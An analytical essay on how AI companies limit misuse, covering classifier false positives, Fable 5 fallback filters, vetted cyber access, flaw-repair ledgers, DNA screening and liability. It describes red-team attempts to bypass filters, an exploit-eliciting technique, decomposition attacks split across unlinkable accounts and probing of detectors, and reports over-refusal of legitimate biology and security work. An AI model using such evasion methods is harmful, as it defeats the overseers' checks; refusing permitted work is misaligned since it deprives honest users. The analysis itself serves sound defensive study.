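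The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on 1 January 2026. The filter ran in "shadow" mode, scoring conversations without interrupting them. Anthropic presents the figure as a refusal rate for harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused and don't report that anyone checked which were harmless. If nearly all were harmless, the false-positive rate is about 0.05%, and it can't be much higher.

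That is only about one query in 2,000. But if only one query in a million is a real attempt to get help with such a weapon, a filter with this rate would flag 499 innocent queries for each real attempt, even if it caught every one. This matters less when the company only refuses to answer than it would if the company suspended everyone it flagged.

### Fable 5 and the weaker model

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Models of its class were good enough at hacking and biology that the company had held back an earlier one from general release. Besides weapons, Fable 5's filters covered requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. When a filter fired, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Vetted organisations could use Fable 5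 with some filters removed, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic has published the list behind the cybersecurity filter, which sorts requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What the filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them, writing programs that exploit a flaw | Block, until the company can better identify trustworthy users |
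| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow |

Anthropic writes that legitimate requests in the second category differ from harmful ones only in who is doing the work and with whose permission. The filter can't determine this from the text, so it blocks both. Anthropic would prefer to allow most requests in the third category. It calls the blocked requests in this category, together with some benign requests, a "safety margin", and made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

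This list doesn't include fraud and scams that involve no hacking. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the activities not on the list, but the results for hacking and weapons don't measure how well any company stops fraud.

A dispute three days after the launch showed that moving the threshold to catch more misuse can also flag more harmless requests. Amazon researchers had reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same flaws, and the researchers' report exposed no ability unique to Fable. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over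 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Anthropic initially hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about building advanced AI models. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic then called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and made it visible. A hidden filter is harder to evade for the same reason that Humbert and Lambin's secret exam questions were, but users it wrongly affects can't complain about it because they can't see it.

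Attackers can still learn from each visible refusal. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says the company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. It applies only in the categories where Anthropic thinks false positives are rarest, including biology, because honest users blocked by mistake pay it too.

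### Who was wrongly diverted?

At launch, Anthropic said the filters diverted at least one request in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure isn't directly comparable with the weapons filter's 0.05%, because a session may contain hundreds of requests and the Fable 5 filters cover many more subjects. Anthropic hasn't published the share of diverted users who were innocent.

Independent testers have supplied some indirect evidence. Their questions are meant to measure a model's ability, so almost none can be an attempt to do harm. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their experience with the launch version.

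| Tester or test | What happened |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, a set of ten tests | About 8% of tasks went to the weaker model, mostly science questions |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | The filters caught about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Fable 5 refused nearly 100% |

Ordinary users ask far fewer advanced science questions than these tests contain, so the percentages are too high to apply to the public. They may be about right for a professional biologist. Many of the diversions were also intentional, since Anthropic had chosen to block nearly all biology at launch. Anthropic sometimes uses "false positive" only for requests that its rules aren't meant to block, which would exclude these intentional diversions, but a student revising for a biology exam loses access to the better model either way.

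The effect of a block on users depended on whether another model answered instead. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and at 55.6% when every block counted as a failure. The filters therefore stopped more than a third of the questions, but users with the fallback still got very good answers. The difference between unblocked and diverted work was larger on longer tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those the filters diverted, though the diverted tasks may also have been harder. Developers who used the API got no fallback unless they had set one up.

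A false alarm inconveniences the user much less if the company sends them to a weaker model instead of refusing, so the company can set a lower threshold for flagging requests. This works only if the weaker model can't do the harm the filter is meant to prevent. In the Fable 5.1 tests, the filters fired so consistently on hacking tasks that Anthropic judged Fable 5.1 no more useful for them than Opus 4.8. The company would have to switch to a safer fallback if attackers found Opus 4.8 good enough.

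### Two rounds of corrections

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August 2026. Staff rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's testing. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework now mostly reach Fable, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model.

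If the new rules are right, Fable could safely have answered about 85% of the biology requests that previously triggered a fallback. Anthropic's later announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, instead describes the 85% as a drop in how often the filter fires on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If so, the share of mistaken fallbacks is unknown. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally fires on dangerous research, but neither page gives the share of harmful requests missed before or after the change.

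With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filter. Part of the drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, while still blocking searches of compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from. A rule change like this can reduce blocks even if the filter is no better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

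Outside testers found the revised filters hard to bypass. Trajectory Labs made more than 6,500 requests over roughly 74 hours, trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws, and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. An automated attacker built by another firm, Gray Swan, got useful information on 2 of 200 sensitive questions, both dual-use. However, Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs, and a real attacker could spend far more time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for its November models, with strong filters on the public version.

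### OpenAI's two stages

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also uses a first stage that takes little compute and a second that takes more. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage picks out dangerous topics, such as biology, while Anthropic's picks out apparent attempts at misuse. OpenAI's July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on the web, describes the second stage. A reasoning model classifies the answer by the kind of biological threat it poses, if any, and determines whether the user may see it.

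A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so a topic filter should miss less misuse. But it also sends every biology student's question to the more resource-intensive stage, which adds more work when the subject is popular. The two companies tested their systems with different questions and different attackers, so their published results don't show which design works better.

### Looking across an account

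A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can miss a plan spread over many, so Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage of all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This includes traffic from business customers who could previously have their data deleted immediately. Anthropic says it uses the stored conversations only for safety, logs all staff access to them, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases. Staff can also use the conversations to find false positives.

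Some customers objected to the storage. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the secret questions. Anthropic has since designed a system in which large customers store the data on their own cloud servers and by default do any human review themselves. When it announced the system in September, it also let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no stored data until the system was ready, which left the account-level layer weaker for those customers.

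An account's history can also protect honest users. Anthropic says it is adding "account trust signals" to the safeguards on its Opus models to reduce wrongful blocks, though it doesn't say which signals it uses or how much they help. A security firm with a long record of ordinary work is less likely to be planning a crime than someone who opened an account that morning, even if both send the same request. But an attacker who steals or buys an old account would benefit from its history.

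Suspending an account requires better evidence than blocking an answer because it is a bigger step. If misuse is as rare as in the example above, a company that suspended users after a single flag would punish mostly innocent people. Repeated flags are stronger evidence, but only if the filter's mistakes are unrelated to each other, and they may not be when a toxicologist's ordinary work triggers the same filter every day.

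### What the threat reports count

Both companies publish reports on misuse they have found and stopped. In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign by a group it believed was backed by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out its extent. It banned the accounts as it identified them, and informed the victims and the authorities.

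In this case the model's training and the filters of the time had failed, and account monitoring caught the group only after some of the break-ins. Detection still ended the campaign and gave the victims a chance to respond. It also gave Anthropic real examples of misuse, which are much scarcer than invented ones.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some engaged in scams, hacking and covert propaganda. It found that most had added AI to their existing methods and gained no new abilities from it. That may well be true of most misuse, but the networks OpenAI caught may also overrepresent clumsy operators who reuse known methods, since they are the easiest to recognise.

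Reports like these include only the misuse that somebody found. If a company bans 1,000 accounts in one quarter and 2,000 in the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have doubled its monitoring staff. The number of banned accounts can also differ from the number of people behind them. Anthropic says that large distillation operations use thousands of fake accounts, so banning a thousand might stop one organisation or only delay it. A company with poor monitoring would report few bans and could look safer than a competitor that searched harder.

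Companies can't calculate a false-negative rate from the number of bans, because nobody knows how many offenders remain. They could estimate one by borrowing Dawson and Sutherland-Smith's method of mixing bought essays with real ones. Testers would imitate misuse realistically but harmlessly from ordinary-looking accounts, without telling the monitoring staff. The company would then publish how many of these imitations the staff found and how long it took them.

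## What would changing incentives mean for AI misuse?

A misuse classifier has to judge whether a request is harmful, often from words an honest user could have typed. AI companies and governments can also make misuse harder or less rewarding without making that judgement.

Becker's model of the decision to offend applies here with few changes. Suppose a criminal expects an AI model's help to add £10,000 to what he makes from breaking into company networks. An anonymous account costs £20 and he sees no chance of it getting him caught, so he signs up. The AI company then restricts such help to people who have proved who they are. A stolen identity costs him £3,000, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that the account will lead the police to him, which would be as bad as losing £100,000. Using the AI model now has an expected cost of £13,000, so he gives up on it.

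| Measure | What it changes for the attacker | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | Price of getting help, chance of getting caught | Honest users who have to apply |
| Repairing flaws in software | Gain | The people who maintain the software |
| Screening DNA orders | Price of materials, chance of getting caught | DNA suppliers and their customers |
| Penalties for users | Penalty | Police and courts |
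| Liability for developers | Nothing directly, but the developer has more reason to stop him | Developers, and honest users they refuse |

### Vetted access

Vetted access means giving a risky capability only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI began such a scheme for security work in February 2026. One reason, according to its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), was that restrictions meant to prevent harm had got in the way of honest work. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that by April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

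OpenAI's checks have several parts.

1. The applicant explains what the access is for. OpenAI asks organisations this on an intake form.
2. Individuals show government identification and go through a "know your customer" check, like the one a bank runs on new customers, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.
3. The applicant signs legal statements and agrees to use the model only for approved work.
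4. Since 1 September 2026, individuals have had to log in with a physical security key. Anyone who doesn't goes back to the ordinary level of access.
5. OpenAI monitors the account afterwards.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the much wider scheme it announced that October, which has three levels. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malicious software, Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a client's systems, and Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards.

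Anthropic and OpenAI have both tested how much help each level gives. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) gives OpenAI's and covers its two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

| Level of access | Anthropic: hacking tasks blocked | OpenAI: advanced hacking requests answered |
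|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 of 50 | 1.5% |
| Defensive work | 46 of 50 | 2.0% |
| Authorised attacks | 0 of 50 | 95.0% |

The columns show that an unvetted user gets almost no help with tasks like these. The companies still need filters to keep unvetted users out, but these filters only have to recognise the topic of a request, not the user's intention. The columns don't show which company is stricter, because the companies used different tasks and OpenAI's last figure is for a model specially trained for security work.

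With vetting, the company makes the difficult judgement about the person instead of the request. It does this once, with documents to examine and more than a few seconds to think, much like a university investigating an essay. But a mistake is more serious, because a company that approves the wrong applicant may give them thousands of answers, while a filter that misses one harmful request lets through only one. A hostile state can set up a real security firm with real staff, and an honest firm can employ a dishonest person.

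Wrongly approving a user is also becoming more dangerous. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model that OpenAI released to selected customers in November wrote working attacks for 948 of 1,724 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* adds that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This reduces accidents, but a user can set a false scope by lying about which systems they are allowed to attack.

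These results measure how much help each group gets, not whether the right people are in each group. In its August announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risk of misuse, but it does not say how many applicants it turned down or how many approved accounts were later misused. A company could estimate its error rate by having testers apply with false credentials and invented purposes, then counting how many it approves.

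Vetting is best suited to specialised work that relatively few people do, such as attacking networks or designing proteins. It would do little against fraud, because scammers need persuasive emails and fluent translations, which millions of honest people also ask for. No company could investigate everyone who makes such requests.

### Whom vetting leaves out

Critics object that vetting excludes legitimate researchers, though some wait only a short time for approval. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude's safeguards blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon.

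Some researchers cannot apply for the access they need. Under Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*, organisations that use its API or enterprise plan can apply for any level, but individuals, including independent researchers and people who hunt for bugs for rewards, can apply only for Defense Access. In Anthropic's own test, that level still blocked 46 of 50 hacking tasks. A skilled independent researcher may therefore pass the identity check and still get much less help than a junior employee of a large firm. Approved users have also had requests refused. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an older OpenAI security model than the one in the table, answered only 57.3% of the advanced requests, and researchers complained about its repeated refusals.

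The other objection is that these schemes give a few companies the power to decide who may use the best tools for finding flaws in everyone's software. These companies also sell security products, so they could gain by rejecting a competitor's application, though this does not show that any of them has abused its position. An applicant who suspects unfair treatment has nobody independent to complain to unless the company or a government provides someone. A professional body could do the vetting instead, as medical boards do for doctors, but it would take time to set up.

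Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, thought the restriction on Mythos Preview sounded necessary because the software industry needed time to prepare. This is a good argument for a temporary restriction, but it depends on defenders using the time well and becomes weaker the longer the restriction lasts.

### Repairing the flaws first

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations responsible for important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a model as good. Particle News' *Anthropic unveils Claude Mythos Preview with partner-only access under Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

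Once a target has patched a software flaw, an attacker gains nothing by trying to exploit it there, whichever AI model he uses. He can still look for another flaw or choose a target that has not installed the patch.

AI companies have paid for part of this work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million for open-source security groups. In August it added a $35 million fund, described in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI offers defenders $1 billion in credits, according to its *Daybreak* page. Credits cost a company less than their face value and can bring it customers. They also don't pay the people who check each reported flaw, write the repair and make sure it breaks nothing else.

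Those people are now the main limit on progress. Anthropic says that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the researcher Patrick Garrity, follows Anthropic's public ledger of flaws and what became of them.

| Anthropic's ledger | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
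|---|---|---|
| Findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In eight weeks the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Garrity calls this "a staggering failure", which is probably too harsh because the ledger is incomplete. Garrity had found 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, and companies that repair their own products often have no reason to tell Anthropic. VulnCheck also sells security products, so it isn't a neutral judge. But even if the true number of fixes were ten times higher, it would still be a small fraction of the findings.

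Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Its response included OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free scans but leaves their maintainers to check the results. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports published so far, confirmed six as minor flaws and had nine left to assess. Only 24% of the 25 reports they had judged were therefore correct, whereas Anthropic claims in its ledger that 94.2% of its checked findings are real. Experts have been searching curl's code for decades, so it may contain unusually few flaws, and other projects could see better results. Still, each false report takes up a maintainer's time, just as a wrongly flagged essay takes up a marker's.

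Garrity also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes another VulnCheck researcher, who counted 1,363 known to have been exploited among the 100,000 published in 2026. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about six of Anthropic's 442, with about a one-in-sixteen chance of two or fewer. Garrity takes the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that defenders repaired the flaws before attackers could exploit them, which was the purpose of the project. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to compare how often attackers exploited similar flaws that defenders repaired early and late.

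### When a repair causes an outage

Rushed repairs can cause new faults. Associated Press' *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) describes a week in November when Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had outages. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and the urgent updates that followed caused some limited outages. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, linked the NSA's outage to these updates, saying some systems had not restarted as expected.

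The evidence for the other outages is weaker. The government and the companies said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack was involved, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Security experts told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that rushed patching was probably a major factor, but they were describing the general trend and had not investigated each failure.

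They do have a plausible explanation. Yuval Itzchakov, the chief technology officer of a security company, said organisations install emergency patches within hours, often without full testing, in parts of a system that everything else relies on. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as in the same month of 2025. If each patch had the same small chance of causing a fault, 20 times as many patches would cause about 20 times as many faults.

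The public suffers much of this harm, through cancelled flights and delayed payments. Delaying a patch to test it is also risky, because attackers can study the published patch to find the flaw. But if attackers are known to use only about 1.4% of published flaws, most organisations could patch the most dangerous ones immediately and test the other patches before installing them. They would sometimes choose wrongly, because no one knows in advance exactly which flaws attackers will use.

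### Screening orders for DNA

A chatbot can supply instructions for a biological weapon, but an attacker also needs physical material. Some biological work starts with synthetic DNA. Laboratories send a sequence to a commercial supplier, which mails them the DNA. Some suppliers charge 7 to 9 cents per base pair, or letter of the sequence, so a gene of 1,000 letters costs about $70 to $90.

Many suppliers already screen their orders voluntarily. The process generally works like this.

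1. The supplier checks who the customer is and where they work.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins.
3. If it finds a close match, a specialist considers what the sequence does and may ask the customer what it is for.
4. The supplier fills the order or refuses it, and may report a suspicious customer to the authorities.

The comparison in the second step is a kind of text matching, and it has a similar weakness. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening* (2026) argues in its title that software can redesign a sequence so that screening misses it. Most matches are innocent, since vaccine researchers order parts of dangerous viruses for good reasons. The customer check helps clear these orders, which a similarity score cannot do.

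Screening is therefore still a form of detection. But the supplier examines an order for physical goods, with a customer's name and a delivery address, and doesn't need to know whether the customer used an AI model, or which one.

In the United States, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill on 29 January that would make screening compulsory, the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate referred it to a committee, and the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker lists no action after its introduction. According to CongressDocket, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to write the rules, so suppliers would not have to comply immediately even if Congress passed the bill.

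The bill would require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. According to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, suppliers would also have to undergo audits and help detect customers who split an order between suppliers, while protecting customers' privacy. Fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies. The rules would apply to every supplier selling to American customers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in favour of compulsory screening. Under a voluntary system, a careful supplier pays for the checks and may lose customers to one that skips them.

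NTI, a security organisation that endorsed the bill, calls screening a "near-term risk-reduction measure". Screening cannot stop someone who already has the material or who buys from a foreign supplier that doesn't screen. Biological attacks are so rare that counting them can't show whether screening works. The bill provides for a more informative check, adversarial testing, in which testers place suspicious orders and record how many get through.

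### Penalties and liability

Hacking and fraud are crimes whether or not the offender uses AI. A longer sentence for using AI would do little to deter offenders who expect never to be caught, and most of the cheaters in the Auburn survey had never been caught. The harshest penalty an AI company can impose itself is usually a ban, which an anonymous user can get around by opening another account.

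Vetting makes both kinds of penalty more effective. A security professional who loses verified access can't easily get it back under another name, and the company has grounds to sue if they lied in the legal statements they signed. Vetting also gives the police a name to start from. None of this deters someone who used a stolen identity or who lives in a country that won't prosecute.

Governments can also penalise the developer. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content*, a blog post, compares AI companies with banks, which American law holds liable for what criminal customers do with their money if the banks chose not to look. Banks responded by checking customers' identities and watching for unusual transactions, and the post describes Anthropic's vetting as the same idea. The comparison is reasonable, although a bank can see a transfer more clearly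 than an AI company can see what someone does with an answer.

Liability may make developers more careful with their safeguards, but it could also make them refuse too much. A company that has to pay for each harmful answer, but pays nothing for turning away an honest user, will set its filters to block more requests, both harmful and legitimate. Under strict liability, it might accept thousands of extra mistaken blocks to stop a few minor frauds. A rule protecting companies that took reasonable precautions would reduce this pressure, but courts would have to decide what was reasonable while the technology was changing.

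Courts would also have to decide how much the model contributed. A burglar who asks a chatbot how locks work may have learned only what he could have found in a library.

There is little direct evidence on whether liability reduces AI misuse. The nearest case in education is Chegg's A$500,000 penalty, and a fine of that size would be minor for a company that can offer $1 billion in credits. Like essay-mill laws, liability for AI developers would probably be easier to enforce against known companies than anonymous suppliers, since a court can fine OpenAI or Anthropic but may be unable to penalize someone who publishes a modified model under a false name.

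### Open-weight models as another supplier

An attacker who fails a vetting check can download an open-weight model instead. Its developer may have trained it to refuse harmful requests, but users can retrain it to comply. When someone runs it on their own computer, no company sees the requests, keeps a log or has an account to suspend.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the best closed ones. OpenAI expected this competition when it launched its vetting scheme in February, writing that many models capable of security work, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. The lag in general ability is only a rough guide to the lag in specific skills, because the gap in hacking or biology may be larger or smaller than the gap in ordinary programming.

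The criminal in the opening example would not pay £13,000 for help that would add £10,000 to his takings. But suppose an open-weight model would add £7,000 and cost £1,000 to run. If he uses that instead, the restriction on the closed model cuts his extra takings by £3,000 rather than £10,000. A year later, an open-weight model may add £10,000, and the restriction would no longer affect him.

The restriction achieves much more if only the strongest models can perform the dangerous task. Someone who needs a complete attack on a well-defended network gains little from a model that completes most of the steps and then fails. In that case, a six-month lead could prevent nearly all such AI-assisted attacks during that time, except any by people who got through the vetting.

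What happens once open-weight models catch up depends on how defenders use the time before then. At the pace in Anthropic's ledger between September and November, six months would add about 50 recorded fixes, against tens of thousands of findings. A longer lead would help, but so would paying more people to check and repair the flaws, and those repairs would still protect the software afterwards.

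Companies also need to decide when to lift a restriction. If weaker models already offer attackers the same capability, as Anthropic found in the dispute over Fable 5, withholding it from unvetted users mostly inconveniences honest people. Companies could reduce that inconvenience by regularly testing the best open-weight models on restricted tasks and dropping the identity check for any task those models do equally well.

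## Which lessons carry over to frontier AI, and which do not?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, treat homework cheating as part of the same problem as phishing, in which a criminal's message tricks people into giving up passwords or money. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email except for its harmful link or attachment, which the AI model that wrote the email never received. The model also has no information about whether an essay question is the user's homework. To stop either kind of misuse completely, it would have to refuse every request for an email or an essay.

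That argument is about single requests. AI companies often have more information than a single request contains, but they also face worse offenders than universities do, so only some of the universities' experience applies to them.

### What an AI company can see and do

A marker sees only the finished essay, whereas an AI company can see the whole exchange, cut off an answer before anyone uses it, and look at all the account's other requests. Narayanan and Kapoor think reviewing an account is much easier than judging one request, because the account may contain hundreds of requests and analysts can sometimes connect them to an attack that has already happened.

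OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-written social media posts and led to a cluster of Russian accounts promoting a supposed Israeli think tank, whose website contained copied academic work. A filter reading a single request for a social media post could hardly have discovered these connections.

The company's disadvantages are just as large. A university that fails to catch half its cheating students still awards most of its degrees to people who earned them, but one missed request for help with a weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths. Serious offenders are also far rarer and more determined than cheating students. Some work for governments and can keep trying for months.

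People who misuse AI can split a harmful project into requests that each look innocent. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a company can stop this if it can group all the requests for one project. When the requests came from accounts that nobody could link, all ten monitoring policies they tested either failed or refused too many honest requests. A university still receives the whole essay if a student asks five friends to write a paragraph each, but an AI company may never see the assembled project.

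### Ten malicious conversations in ten million

Serious offenders are rare, which limits what a company can do with a flag. For example, a company might screen 10 million conversations, of which 10 are malicious. If its filter catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it will flag 9 malicious conversations and about 10,000 others.

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
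| All conversations | 10 | 9,999,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | About 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 1 | About 9,990,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. To make half the flags correct, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate by a factor of more than a thousand, to roughly one in 1.1 million.

Automatic punishment is therefore unacceptable. Banning everyone the filter flagged would remove about 10,000 innocent people along with nine offenders, and the offenders would probably be the quickest to open new accounts. Refusing to answer is easier to justify. It would interrupt one honest conversation in a thousand and stop nine of the ten malicious ones, which is a reasonable trade-off for requests about biological weapons.

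Human review is also possible if there aren't too many flags. At five minutes each, 10,000 flags would keep about 100 people busy for a day. But *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI was handling more than 2 billion queries a day in 2025. If a filter flagged one query in a thousand, reviewers would face 2 million flags a day, enough work for roughly 21,000 people. A second automated check can make the task manageable. Suppose it keeps 90% of the correct flags in the example and clears 99% of the false ones. Reviewers would then get about 8 real cases and 100 false ones, provided the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

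Tests of real detectors show the same problem at much higher base rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) covers software meant to detect when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless run 88% of the time. But when 2% of runs were attacks, it raised 12 false alarms for every correct one. At 0.1%, its estimated precision was 0.4%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests models that try to predict unethical behaviour, assumed a base rate of 8%. No model both caught at least three quarters of the bad cases and reached 70% precision.

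According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff read a flagged conversation in context and consider any pattern in the user's behaviour before deciding whether to ban the account. Users can appeal. OpenAI tells the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

A high threshold for calling the police protects innocent users, but it can be too high. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account over activity related to gun violence but did not tell the police, because it judged that the conversations did not meet its standard for a referral. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The detector had worked and the ban had cut off access to that account, but neither prevented the killings. OpenAI's chief executive has apologised for not alerting the police, and victims' families and the provincial government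 are suing. Jung (2026), a lawyer writing for the Korean news site iNews24, notes that nobody has yet established whether a report would have prevented the attack.

### Fewer detected cases need not mean less misuse

This lesson transfers fully, because companies' counts of misuse include only what they found.

OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from. The 126,597 child-safety reports that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists for the first half of the year have the same problem.

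Universities can estimate how much cheating they miss by surveying students anonymously. Some students lie, but the surveys have revealed a great deal of cheating that staff never detected. AI developers can't survey a representative sample of hackers. Companies that fight spam and fraud have had the same problem for years. *Challenges faced while training an AI to combat abuse*, a guide to building abuse filters, lists the lack of reliable data on attacks among the main obstacles, because attackers hide what they do.

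An AI company that stores conversations can check its old filter by running a new one over past traffic and counting the misuse that the old one missed. This count is a minimum, because it leaves out misuse that both filters miss.

### Blocked users move elsewhere

The lesson that detection pushes cheaters toward other methods carries over partly. Even in universities, this displacement is less certain than people often assume. Australian students did not admit to more contract cheating while universities were adopting text matching. An easy new method also doesn't necessarily create more cheats. The Irish Times (2024) reports that up to 70% of American high school students had long admitted some form of cheating, and that Stanford researchers found the proportion unchanged nearly a year after ChatGPT's release. Some students may have switched methods.

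Whether a blocked AI user switches to another model depends on what they wanted. A scammer who needs fluent emails can get them from an open-weight model and will notice little difference. Someone who needs the best available hacking model has no equally good alternative until open-weight models catch up. People who were only curious may give up.

Displacement also removes people from an AI company's view, but not from a university's. A student who switches from copying to an essay mill still hands the essay in to the same university, which gets another chance to notice. A criminal who switches to a model on his own computer no longer uses the company's systems, so by blocking minor misuse, the company may lose the chance to see him attempt something worse.

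Honest users may find it harder than attackers to switch AI tools. CSO Online's *When AI safety constrains defenders more than attackers* (2026) argues that security teams have to use the AI tools their employers have approved, and that these tools struggle with realistic exercises because the prompts look like attacks. Attackers don't need an employer's approval to switch tools, so a restriction they can avoid may mostly slow down defenders.

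### People who can test against a detector learn to pass it

The lesson that people can test their evasions against a detector also carries over partly. A student can run an essay through a public AI-text detector as often as he likes without the university finding out. To test the filter on a hosted model, an attacker has to send requests to the company's servers. The company can record them, notice that someone is probing, and close the account.

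An AI developer can also make each test less informative to attackers. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a proposal from the safety research organisation Redwood Research, suggests using several monitoring models and randomly choosing which ones check a given request. A disguise that worked once might then fail the next time. Humbert and Lambin gained a similar advantage by keeping their exam questions secret, but most lecturers set work that students can discuss and rehearse.

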